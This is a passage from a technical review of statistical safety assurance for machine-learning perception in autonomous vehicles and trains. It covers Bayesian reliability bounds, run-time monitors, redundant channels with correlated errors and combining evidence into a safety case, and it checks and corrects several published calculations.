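In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to CBI and any other calculation that treats all miles alike. In his invented example, vehicles drive in five kinds of conditions. The hardest kind is expected to make up 10 per cent of driving and has an expected accident rate of 0.0066 per mile, compared with 0.0013 in the easiest. Five vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in the hardest conditions.

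The expected accident rate falls in all five conditions. But Popov also uses the 500 miles to update the operational profile, which raises the share of the hardest conditions to about 23 per cent, so the expected overall rate rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025. Someone who only counted the 500 miles as successes would have lowered their estimate.

Whether the increase is justified depends on why the vehicles were in such difficult conditions. If their routes were typical of future use, the old profile was wrong and the warning is valuable. But if testers chose those routes to learn more about the hardest conditions, the miles are not evidence about future use. With the original profile, the expected rate falls to 0.00195.

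Popov also compares how confident each method would make an assessor that the accident rate is below a given limit:

| Limit per mile | Before the 500 miles | CBI, as published | CBI, recalculated | Complete prior, all miles alike | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8 per cent | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.002 | 41.2 per cent | 53.6 | 41.2 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 0.003 | 82.1 per cent | 92.6 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 76.3 |

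The published CBI figure of 92.6 per cent cannot be right. CBI gives the lowest confidence compatible with the stated belief, so it cannot exceed the 91.2 per cent from a complete prior that satisfies the same belief. The calculation appears to combine the prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.003 with the probability of the test result at a rate of 0.001. If both values are for the same rate, CBI gives a confidence equal to the prior confidence. Popov's main point still holds after the correction, because the model with separate conditions gives less confidence than CBI at all three limits.

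He also objects that CBI overreacts to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, the CBI confidence that the rate is at most 0.002 drops to about 1 in 30,000, while the model with separate conditions still gives 34 per cent. Much of this drop comes from the lower limit of 1 in 100,000 that he chose for the CBI calculation, because a vehicle with a rate that low would almost never have two accidents in 500 miles.

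Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI is conservative only for a given body of evidence and a given statistical model. If an assessor knows the road conditions but leaves them out, CBI may not be conservative compared with a model that includes them. CBI would have been conservative in Popov's example if it had included the conditions. They regard their own result about false alarms and misses as another example of this limit.

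The reply is correct, but it is a large concession in practice. A reader of a safety case may take "conservative" to mean that the true situation is unlikely to be worse, when it means only that, within the chosen model, no other prior would give a lower answer. Popov's model makes a strong assumption too, that evidence from one condition reveals nothing about the others. Counting all miles alike is the opposite extreme, because it treats a mile driven in sunshine as being as informative about snow as a mile driven in snow.

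In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues group related tasks, so that results for programming in Python also affect the estimate for C++, but not the estimate for legal questions. They weight the tasks by how often users request them. They also use a set of priors instead of one and report the whole range of resulting estimates, so a reader can see the worst case and how much the conclusion depends on the prior. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

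### Releasing a system in stages

Some evidence becomes available only after release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only large-scale operation can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but that uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to allow such operation. The paper proposes releasing the car once its expected safety is acceptable, provided that the developer also has rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and feedback from cars on the road.

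Releasing a system in stages limits what can go wrong while the uncertainty is still large. Salako and Muhammad describe a form of this called confidence bootstrapping, in which an assessor uses CBI to calculate the lowest probability that the next stage will be free of failures. Suppose the assessor is again 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and that the component has recognised 1,000 independent signs without an error:

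| Signs in the next stage | Least probability of no error, with the prior | Probability with no prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 1,000 | 96.4 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 9,000 | 84.9 per cent | 10 per cent |

The last column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Small steps are safer than large ones, and each error-free step makes the next one safer. After 10,000 error-free signs, the lower bound on the probability that the next 1,000 will also be error-free rises from 96.4 to 98.6 per cent.

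Companies often expand from city to city. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026), Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to launch in London later that year. The calculation above applies to more driving under the same conditions. A new city may have different weather, traffic or signs, so the first stage there cannot simply build on the total from the other cities.

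Between stages, engineers also need to notice quickly if performance gets worse. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested a method for this on a simulated detector of traffic cones. The method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Before operation, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During operation, the method examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without violations slowly increase belief in the claim, while a violation immediately turns some of that belief into disbelief.

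They deliberately give violations more weight than Bayes' rule would. This makes sense for an alarm, but the resulting number is no longer the probability that an error rate is below a limit. The simulation also supplied the true position of every cone. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to identify what the detector had missed.

### Evidence from before an update or a change in conditions

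Manufacturers update their software while they collect evidence about it. Zhao and colleagues examine how much an error-free record of version A supports version B. The assessor needs one more belief, the confidence φ that B is no worse than A. With e at 1 in 100,000, b at 1 in 10,000, 90 per cent prior confidence in version A and a goal of 95 per cent, their formula gives the following requirements for B:

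| Error-free inputs for version A | φ = 100 per cent | φ = 99 per cent | φ = 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,300 | 9,500 | 23,300 |
| 8,300 | 0 | 2,400 | 21,900 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 29,900 |

If B is certainly no worse than A, every input that A handled counts for B as well. A's record is still useful if there is a 1 per cent chance that B is worse. If the chance is 20 per cent, A's record adds almost nothing, and a very long record even increases the amount of testing B needs, because a sceptic can attribute A's long success to A being nearly perfect, which makes it easier to believe that B is worse. In the version for whole vehicles, after 69 million miles with A, B must still drive 19 million miles if φ, the probability that B is no worse than A, is 99 per cent, and 170 million miles if φ is 80 per cent.

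An assessor with 80 per cent confidence might do better to assess B independently, using prior evidence about B. If that evidence supports 90 per cent confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, then 8,300 error-free inputs are enough. But the developers would have to justify that confidence for the retrained network and could not simply carry it over from A.

If engineers have stored the images that version A of a classifier received in operation, they can often replace much of this reasoning by testing version B on those images. The images count as new test data for B if their labels are reliable, the camera is unchanged and the developers did not use them to train or improve B. A general trend towards fewer errors is much weaker evidence. As Zhao and colleagues point out, some updates make a system worse, and an engineer who extrapolates the trend will not find out until the next failure.

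When operating conditions change, the network stays the same but receives each kind of input at a different rate. If engineers have kept separate results for each slice, they can weight them by the new frequencies and run further tests only where the existing evidence is no longer sufficient. Popov considers this a major advantage of recording the conditions. If engineers have kept only a single total for all miles, they can't do this, and an assessor may have to start again.

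No weighting can account for a condition that did not exist before, such as a new type of street light that flickers on camera. If such scenes make up 1 in 1,000 stop-sign images and the component misses every sign in them, those misses alone add 0.001 to its error rate, half of its limit of 0.002. At 1 in 500, they add the full 0.002, however many error-free images came before. An engineer therefore needs to check regularly whether recent images resemble those behind the earlier evidence, and to stop relying on the old bound when they do not.

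## Measures that catch the error during operation

A run-time measure is a monitor, second channel or check that detects or neutralises an error during operation. When a monitor on board a vehicle marks an answer as doubtful, the vehicle can slow down, ask the driver to take over or, as Kläs and colleagues suggest, switch to a less capable algorithm whose safety is easier to prove. The component still misses as many signs as before, but the vehicle handles more of those misses.

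A flagged miss does not count against the limit of 0.002, which is reasonable only if the vehicle reliably acts on the flag. If a monitor flags 30 per cent of misses and the vehicle responds too late to one flag in ten, the vehicle responds in time to only 27 per cent of misses.

### How many misses a monitor flags

A monitor may use the network's own score, signs of poor image quality such as darkness or blur, or a second model that predicts when the network will be wrong. The engineer needs to know what share of the target errors the monitor flags. If the miss rate is 0.002 per image and the monitor flags 30 per cent of misses, the rate of unflagged misses is 0.0014 per image.

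Only the misses in a test provide evidence about this share, and there are few of them. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a component with a miss rate of about 0.002 misses roughly 200 signs in 100,000 images, and the monitor flags 85 of these misses, or 42.5 per cent. Here the engineer needs a lower bound, because overestimating the monitor would be dangerous. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the bound is only about 30 per cent. The same calculation for smaller and larger tests gives:

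| Stop-sign images tested | Misses | Misses flagged | Share supported at 99.99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40 | 17 | 17 per cent |
| 100,000 | 200 | 85 | 30 per cent |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 850 | 38 per cent |

A monitor is harder to test when its component makes fewer errors. If the component missed only 0.0002 of signs, the engineer would need a million images to collect 200 misses. Because successive images are not independent, the 200 missed images may show only 40 different signs, which would put the result closer to the first row.

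Targeted tests produce misses more quickly, but perhaps not in the same mixture as in operation. Suppose half of all misses in operation involve snow, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 42.5 per cent. In a test where nine misses in ten involve snow, it would be 72.5 per cent. The engineer can correct for this by weighting the detection rate for each slice by that slice's share of the misses in operation, not its share of the images.

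A monitor that relies on the network's score will also fail to catch errors that occur without near misses, such as when the component classifies the sign with a sticker as an advertisement.

### The price in false alarms

A monitor that flags every image catches every miss, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Kläs and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for their monitor, but the invented test drive at the beginning shows how many false alarms even a low rate can produce. In that test, the monitor flagged 10 of the 30 misses and 440 of the 99,000 images without a stop sign. Its false-alarm rate was below one in 200, but it still raised 44 false alarms for every miss it caught, because images without a sign are so much more common.

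A camera that takes ten images a second would produce about 160 such flags an hour. Many would probably come in short runs, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but a vehicle that braked for each one would endanger the traffic behind it. A driver asked to take over that often might soon ignore the requests.

Engineers can raise the monitor's threshold, which reduces false alarms but also means the monitor catches fewer misses. They can also have the vehicle respond only when the monitor flags several images in a row. Either way, they must choose the rule before the final test and measure the detection rate for that rule. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the detection rate because ordinary images are plentiful.

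### Inputs from outside the ODD

A component may also receive out-of-scope inputs, such as a stop sign in France or a new design of sign in Germany. Nobody can test all such inputs representatively, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on every one. They use past vehicle locations, recorded images, the rate at which traffic signs have changed and expert judgement to estimate how often such inputs occur. In their example, the estimate is 0.0005, a quarter of the limit for misses.

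A satellite position check can reduce the rate of undetected out-of-scope inputs. If half of the out-of-scope inputs arise because the vehicle is outside Germany, and the check detects this in 99 per cent of cases, it catches 49.5 per cent of all out-of-scope inputs and leaves a rate of about 0.00025. Engineers can gather evidence for the 99 per cent figure, for example by driving back and forth across the border and comparing the check's results with the vehicle's true position.

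A general novelty detector compares each image with the images from development and flags those that look unfamiliar. To measure its detection rate, an engineer would need a representative sample of everything outside the ODD, including sign designs that do not exist yet. Testing it on French streets or photographs of cats would only show how well it detects those kinds of images. Kläs and colleagues conclude that engineers can measure such a detector's false-alarm rate and compare the detector with others on the same data, but cannot justify an absolute detection rate. They recommend installing one as a last line of defence and leaving it out of the calculation.

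An unfamiliar appearance is also only a rough indication that an input is out of scope. A French stop sign looks almost the same as a German one, so a novelty detector is unlikely to flag it, while the position check works however familiar the sign looks. Conversely, a sign with a garland in a German village may look very unusual but is within the ODD.

SafeML is a family of monitors that use statistical distances to compare inputs in operation with the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, added one to a simulated platoon of automated vehicles closely following one driven by a person. A network trained on German traffic signs reads the speed limits. For each of the three colour channels, the monitor calculates how far the values in the image would have to move to match those in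 the training data. It then draws random resamples and calculates what share of them are at least as far from the training data. If this share is 1 per cent or less for any colour, the formula marks the image as unreliable, although the paper's explanation says at one point that all three colours must deviate. The platoon's risk model combines this flag with speed, distance and sensor quality, and can switch the vehicles to a simpler form of cruise control.

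If the resampling works as intended, the check on each colour falsely flags about 1 per cent of ordinary images, so the monitor flags between 1 and 3 per cent. At ten images a second, that is 360 to about 1,100 false flags an hour. The monitor would probably also fail to flag the sticker on the stop sign, which changes only a few pixels and barely affects the distribution of colours. Another version of SafeML compares values from the network's last layer instead, which might help if the sticker has an unusual effect on those values.

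Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe earlier SafeML results as promising in applications from detecting network intrusions to inspecting wind turbine blades. Their own study used a simulation to examine the potential gain in safety, not real-time performance. Such a simulation can show how a vehicle might use the monitor's output, but not what share of misses the monitor would catch on a real road.

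### Two channels and the misses they share

A second channel can look for stop signs independently of the first. If the vehicle stops whenever either channel reports a sign, it runs the sign only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose each channel misses 1 sign in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both channels miss 1 sign in a million. If the second channel misses 5 per cent of the signs that the first one misses, both miss 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as many. Reducing each channel's miss rate to a tenth would reduce the rate at which both miss to a hundredth if their misses were independent, but only to a tenth if the second channel still missed 5 per cent of the signs that the first one missed.

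Gottschalk and colleagues express this in terms of the correlation ρ between the channels' errors. If both channels have the same small error rate p, the joint rate is approximately

P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

so for rare errors, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's errors that the other also makes. They measured it for pairs of simple networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs, and for sets of five networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles:

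| Networks | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Same images, same training data | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Same images, separate training data | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| Different views of the same digit | about 0.25 |
| Different views, strongly trained to make different errors | 0.15 |

Changing a network's structure or starting weights had little effect on the correlation between the networks' errors. Training the networks to make different errors reduced the correlation but also lowered their accuracy. For letters, the correlation fell below 0.3 only when average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 per cent.

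These networks were wrong on between 8 and 34 per cent of the letters and photographs, so the correlations may not apply to a component that misses 1 sign in 1,000. Cameras and laser scanners might also share fewer errors than two views of the same digit. But the results make it hard to defend assuming independence without evidence.

Agreement between the channels is also weak evidence that both are right. In the letter experiments, when both networks were relatively confident, their errors almost always coincided. Some of these cases may be mislabelled examples, which any good network would appear to get wrong. The rest are troubling because a confidence-based monitor would miss the same errors as the second network.

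A second channel that does not depend on images can reduce shared misses. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list checks against maps and satellite positions among the possible measures. Snow and low sun do not affect a map. If the map lacks 1 per cent of stop signs, the component misses 0.2 per cent, and the causes are unrelated, both miss 2 signs in 100,000. But suppose 1 sign in 1,000 is a temporary roadworks sign, which the map never includes, and the component misses 5 per cent of these because they stand low and are often dirty. These signs alone add 5 shared misses per 100,000 signs.

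Stopping when either channel reports a sign also increases false alarms. If each channel reports a sign in 60 of 99,000 images without one, and no image fools both channels, there are 120 false alarms. Stopping only when both channels report a sign would remove most false alarms, but the vehicle would then miss every sign that either channel misses.

### Whether redundancy reduces testing

Independent channels would make testing much easier. Two of them could each miss about 4.5 per cent of signs and still meet a limit of 0.002 together, because 0.045² is about 0.002. An engineer could show this at 95 per cent confidence overall with about 80 error-free images per channel, compared with 1,497 for a single channel meeting the limit alone.

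Gottschalk and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their estimate of 1.5 trillion labelled frames for an automated vehicle. With two independent channels, they reduce this to 52 million. However, they calculate the reduction per kilometre and apply it to frames. Using frames throughout gives about 5 million. If the channels have a correlation of only 0.01, the requirement rises to about 37 billion frames.

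Engineers therefore have to prove that the correlation is low, which takes a lot of data. With N images, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√N. To show that it is no larger than the permitted error rate of each channel, which is the square root of the joint limit p, the engineer needs

N ≈ z² / p

where z depends on the confidence level. For the stop-sign limit at 95 per cent confidence, this is about 1,350 images. With 1,497 images and no joint misses, the engineer could test the pair directly, without any assumption about independence. In other words, the data needed to justify the shortcut are about as extensive as the data it was supposed to save.

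A second channel can still make the system much more likely to pass the direct test. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the test requires 4,601 images without a miss. A single channel with a miss rate of 0.002 would pass only once in 10,000 attempts. Two such channels that share 5 per cent of their misses have a joint miss rate of 0.0001 and would pass more than six times in ten.

### A vote among three sign classifiers

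Gao and colleagues trained three different networks on the same German traffic-sign images. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights for the votes and the other half to compare methods. They then repeated the comparison with a new random split of the same images. Severe errors are those that may lead to a serious accident:

| Method | Severe errors, first split | Severe errors, second split |
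|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 17 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 17 | 16 |
| Weighted average of the networks' scores | 11 | 14 |

The majority vote made no fewer severe errors than the best single network. The weighted average made six fewer in the first split and two fewer in the second, so the gain is uncertain, especially because the two splits share many images.

The overall accuracies help explain the disappointing vote. In the first split, the three networks were wrong on 5.8, 2.6 and 1.9 per cent of images. A vote can be wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 19 of the 6,315 images, but the vote was wrong on about 134. The networks evidently misclassified many of the same signs.

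The rule for resolving disagreements also matters, because a badly designed vote can be worse than no vote. When all three networks disagreed, the majority vote used the answer of the least accurate one. On images altered by a strong attack, the majority vote made 338 severe errors, compared with 118 for the best single network and 48 for the weighted average. The experiment concerned confusions between signs, so it does not show how often all three networks would fail to report a stop sign.

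### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues use redundancy on a larger scale for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. Their obstacle detector has three modules, each with two cameras and two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, apart from faults in the hardware or the voter, which are insignificant according to their analysis.

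They assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded camera data twice a day. If all channels are independent, the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One module misses | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Missed obstacles per hour | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tolerable rate per hour | | 10⁻⁷ |

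The result is about 300 times better than required. The stated rate for a single module is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the stated inputs imply 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This miscalculation does not affect the final result. Peleska and colleagues repeat the conclusion that such a detector could be certified for freight trains today, though they consider this infeasible for high-speed passenger trains.

The margin depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose the first channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and each further channel then misses the same obstacle with some higher probability:

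| Probability that each further channel also misses | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.04 (independent) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.125 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

A probability of 0.2 roughly matches Gottschalk and colleagues' results for networks with different views, and 0.6 roughly matches their results for networks that see the same image. With either value, the error rate would exceed the tolerable rate. A single common cause, such as a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast at dusk, would also push it over that limit if it hid more than about 1 in 830,000 obstacles from all six channels.

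Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images no longer contain any shapes, which would stop the train. For other causes, they propose a test of independence but report no results from it. An algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's output, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. This probably does not show whether the channels' misses are independent. Two good channels should both rely on pixels that show the obstacle, so their pixels ought to be related even if their misses are not. Poor channels might use different pixels and still both fail in the dark.

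The European standard for railway signalling, EN 50129, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and a trained network's misses are not such faults. Thomas and Conrad therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for errors left by imperfect training. Their design lets any one of six channels stop the train, so false alarms could be up to six times as frequent as with one channel. They list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal in its own right.

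They also describe safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains whose target is a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may miss one dangerous obstacle in 100. With two encounters a day, Gleirscher and colleagues' tolerable rate allows one miss in about 830,000 encounters, which is more than 8,000 times as strict. Thomas and Conrad cite a finding that train drivers can prevent only about 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility, so a comparison with drivers would hardly justify the stricter figure.

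The project's safety argument has five parts: development processes suited to perception, redundancy in the architecture, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation. With a target of 1 per cent, engineers can check the effect of the redundancy directly. Two channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles would meet the target even if they shared a quarter of their misses, and 299 independent encounters without a joint miss would be enough to demonstrate, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system meets it. The same test would need about 2.5 million encounters for the stricter target.

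## Combining the evidence into one bound

Tests, label checks, monitors and position checks each produce a separate figure, but the stop-sign component has to meet a single limit of 0.002. To combine these figures, Kläs and colleagues divide all images with a stop sign into two groups. Most come from inside the ODD, while a share p_out comes from outside it, for instance from France.

Inside the ODD, the component misses a sign with a probability of at most p_test, the upper bound from the test. The monitor flags a share d of these misses, so a share 1 − d goes unnoticed. Outside the ODD, they assume that the component misses every sign, so only a check that detects a share d_out of out-of-scope inputs can help. Weighting the two groups by their frequencies gives

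p ≤ p_test(1 − p_out)(1 − d) + p_out(1 − d_out)

The engineer uses upper bounds for p_test and p_out and lower bounds for the two detection rates.

The published formula has p_test(1 − p_out − d) as its first term. This subtracts slightly too much, because it counts misses flagged by the monitor in all images rather than only in those from the ODD. In the example below, the difference is less than 4 in 10 million, but it would matter if many inputs were out of scope. With p_out = 0.2 and d = 0.9, the factor in parentheses would be −0.1 instead of 0.08. Kläs and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring d to be at most 1 − p_out.

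### The worked example

In their example, p_out is 0.0005, d is 0.30 and d_out is 0.495. Undetected out-of-scope images contribute 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025, which leaves 0.00175 of the limit for misses inside the ODD. Dividing this by 0.9995 × 0.70 gives a permitted test error rate of about 0.0025, which is higher than the limit because the monitor flags some of the misses. The engineer has to add a label error rate of 0.001 to the rate of counted misses, which reduces the permitted rate of counted misses to 0.0015.

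The following table adds the evidence step by step. The last column applies the exact binomial bound at 99.99 per cent confidence:

| Evidence included | Permitted test error rate | After label errors | Counted misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope images, none detected | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Monitor that flags 30 per cent of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 76 |
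| Position check that detects 49.5 per cent of out-of-scope images | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | about 105 |

A component that produces 50 counted misses on average would almost certainly fail under the conditions in the second row and pass under those in the fourth. Without the run-time measures, the manufacturer would have to improve the network or give up the claim.

The value of p_out must be a share of stop-sign images, but fleet records usually give a share of time or distance. If stop signs were twice as common per kilometre across the border, a vehicle that drove 0.05 per cent of its distance there would collect about 0.1 per cent of its stop-sign images there.

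Kläs and colleagues also treat p_out as growing over time, as sign designs, buildings and road users change. If the bound on the test error rate, including label errors, is 0.002, the combined bound is about 0.00165. Suppose redesigned signs then raise p_out from 0.0005 to 0.00085. The position check cannot detect them, and the combined bound reaches the limit even though the component has not changed, so a bound of this kind needs an expiry date.

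### What more test images cannot remove

If the component passed a test of unlimited size without a single counted miss, the bound would still be

0.001 × 0.9995 × 0.70 + 0.0005 × 0.505 ≈ 0.00095

This is the lowest value the calculation can give. About 0.0007 of it comes from label errors that might hide misses, and 0.00025 from undetected out-of-scope images.

To claim a rate of one in a million, the engineer would have to lower the floor. If the allowance were split equally between label errors and out-of-scope images, at most one label in 1.4 million could be wrong, and at most one stop-sign image in two million could be both out of scope and undetected, which is about 500 times lower than in the example. Even a position check that recognised every border crossing would leave a rate of 0.00025, because half of the out-of-scope images come from inside Germany.

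The floor of 0.00095 may also be too low. The calculation assumes that the monitor flags 30 per cent of the misses hidden by label errors, but the engineer measured this rate on counted misses. If a sign is so covered in snow that the annotator overlooked it, the monitor may treat it as an ordinary white board. If the monitor flags none of the hidden misses, the floor rises to 0.00125 and the permitted rate of counted misses falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

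### When the monitor's rate no longer fits

The product p_test(1 − d) is valid only if p_test and d apply to the same misses. Suppose again that half of all misses involve snow, and that the monitor flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It then flags 42.5 per cent of all misses, so a miss rate of 0.002 gives an unflagged rate of 0.00115. The developers then retrain the network until it no longer misses snowy signs. The miss rate halves to 0.001, but the monitor rarely flags the remaining misses, so the unflagged rate falls only to 0.00095. An engineer who kept the old detection rate would underestimate it at about 0.0006.

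If the monitor runs on the same test images as the component, the engineer can avoid this mistake by counting unflagged misses directly. Leaving label errors aside, suppose the component misses 200 signs in 100,000 images and the monitor flags 85 of those misses. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the miss rate is at most 0.0026 and the detection rate is at least 0.30, so the rate of unflagged misses is at most 0.0018. Including the out-of-scope images brings the total to about 0.0021, and the component fails. But a single bound on the 115 unflagged misses gives 0.0016 and a total of about 0.0019, so the component passes on the same data. Multiplying the separate bounds is stricter because it allows for bad luck in both estimates at once. Separate factors are still useful if the engineer has tested the monitor on other images, provided those images contain the same mixture of misses.

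### How confident the combined result is

The formula contains five uncertain figures: the rate of counted misses, the label error rate, the share of out-of-scope images and the two detection rates. If each has a bound with 99.99 per cent confidence, the combined bound has at least 99.95 per cent confidence. Each bound may be wrong in up to one case in 10,000, so in the worst case, where these failures never coincide, at least one of the five is wrong in five cases in 10,000. This reasoning, known as a union bound, applies even if the estimates depend on one another.

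The engineer can reach 99.99 per cent overall by requiring 99.998 per cent for each figure. This changes the numbers in the example only slightly. The monitor's supported detection rate falls from 30 to about 29 per cent, and the permitted number of counted misses falls from about 105 to about 98. An engineer who checks labels would need about 10,800 without an error instead of 9,206.

However, p_out and d_out depend partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues say that such estimates should be pessimistic enough for the required confidence level. But nobody can verify that an expert who claims 99.99 per cent confidence is wrong only once in 10,000 judgements. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would require about 30,000 earlier judgements by the same expert, all correct.

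If each of the two judgements has a 95 per cent chance of being cautious enough, the union bound gives a joint confidence of only about 90 per cent. The extra test images that raised the confidence in the miss rate from 95 to 99.99 per cent then make little difference. A conditional result would be clearer, for example that the rate is at most 0.002 with 99.97 per cent confidence if p_out is at most 0.0005 and d_out is at least 0.495. A reader can then examine the two conditions separately. If out-of-scope images were about five times as common as the experts believe, the component could not pass even with a perfect test.

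The formula also assumes that the vehicle runs the same network that the laboratory tested. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, emphasises that performance guarantees must still hold after the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft. Engineers often simplify a network to fit it on smaller hardware, which may change some of its answers. The most direct remedy is to run the final test on the hardware that the vehicle will use.

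### The number beside the duty to reduce risk

A safety case typically has to show both that the risk is tolerable and that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Meeting a limit may therefore not be enough if the manufacturer could easily have done better. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines this British regulatory principle as a duty to reduce risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the cost typically has to be "grossly disproportionate" before a company may stop.

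Kläs and colleagues accordingly give their safety case two branches. In one, the manufacturer argues that it has avoided and removed faults as far as practicable. In the other, it argues that the probability of an undetected error meets the limit. The second branch contains a claim that engineers derived the limit correctly, followed by claims about each part of the formula:

| Claim | Evidence in the example | Basis for confidence |
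|---|---|---|
| Counted misses are rare enough | Test on 100,000 images | Random sampling |
| Labels are accurate enough | Repeated labelling | Sampling, if the second labels are better than the first |
| The monitor flags 30 per cent of misses | 85 of 200 misses flagged | Sampling, for the same mixture of misses |
| Out-of-scope images are rare | Fleet records, past changes to signs | Largely judgement |
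| The position check detects 49.5 per cent of them | Border tests, assumed share abroad | Tests for the check, judgement for the share |

Good design and careful training help the component meet the limit, but they are not in this table. Kläs and colleagues consider them necessary for reaching the target, but not evidence of how often the remaining faults will cause errors.

Each branch covers cases that the other would miss. Suppose the component meets its limit with a bound of 0.0019, but a lens coating that costs five euros would halve the number of misses. The second branch is complete, but the manufacturer would struggle to defend the first, the ALARP branch, without the coating. The ALARP branch matters most where the limit is lenient. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new warning that protects operators from a small risk that people have always accepted. Even an unreliable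 warning is better than none, so the limit could be very high, and a manufacturer that only had to meet it would have little reason to improve the warning.

The calculation still has to include the label errors that remain after a reasonable effort to remove them. A manufacturer cannot neglect these errors on the grounds that it has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Kläs and colleagues reject that argument because experience from data science projects suggests that making labels good enough to neglect their errors would usually take far more effort than is practicable.

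### Recording doubt about the assumptions

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, record doubts about the assumptions behind a bound at marked places in the safety case, which they call assurance claim points. The method comes from earlier work by Hawkins and others. At each point, the engineer adds a separate argument that gives reasons to believe the assertion made there, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are tolerable.

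These points concern assertions about context, evidence and inference. An assertion about context might be that the vehicle will be used only on public streets in Germany. One about evidence might be that the 100,000 images are representative of those streets. One about inference might be that the component can exceed its limit only through undetected misses and out-of-scope images. Assertions about inference are easy to overlook because no number in the formula represents them.

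Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty on a scale taken from work by Dow. The examples here apply it to the stop-sign component:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How events vary by chance | Whether the component will miss the next sign |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a figure | The confidence bound on the miss rate |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is valid and complete | Whether the test images match the operational profile |
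| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure of the problem | Whether misses have a cause that nobody has thought of |

Statistical methods can handle the first two levels. An engineer may be able to give a subjective probability at the third level, but only a qualitative judgement at the fourth. A bound with 99.99 per cent confidence may therefore rest on an assumption whose probability nobody can reliably estimate.

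Burton and Herd illustrate this with a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs to a pedestrian detector. Engineers can measure the monitor's detection rate in a well-defined experiment, which resolves the doubts at the first two levels. The doubts at the third and fourth levels remain, partly because it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar input or some other weakness caused a given error.

Some researchers convert all these doubts into one confidence value, for example with Bayesian networks. Burton and Herd point out that this requires a reliable value for every part of the argument, and that these values are partly subjective. They prefer to reduce the doubt by simplifying the task. For example, if a pedestrian detector has to recognise every obstacle, human or not, nobody needs a complete definition of a pedestrian. A manufacturer could also limit the stop-sign component to a few mapped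 bus routes, and extend its use as experience removes particular doubts.

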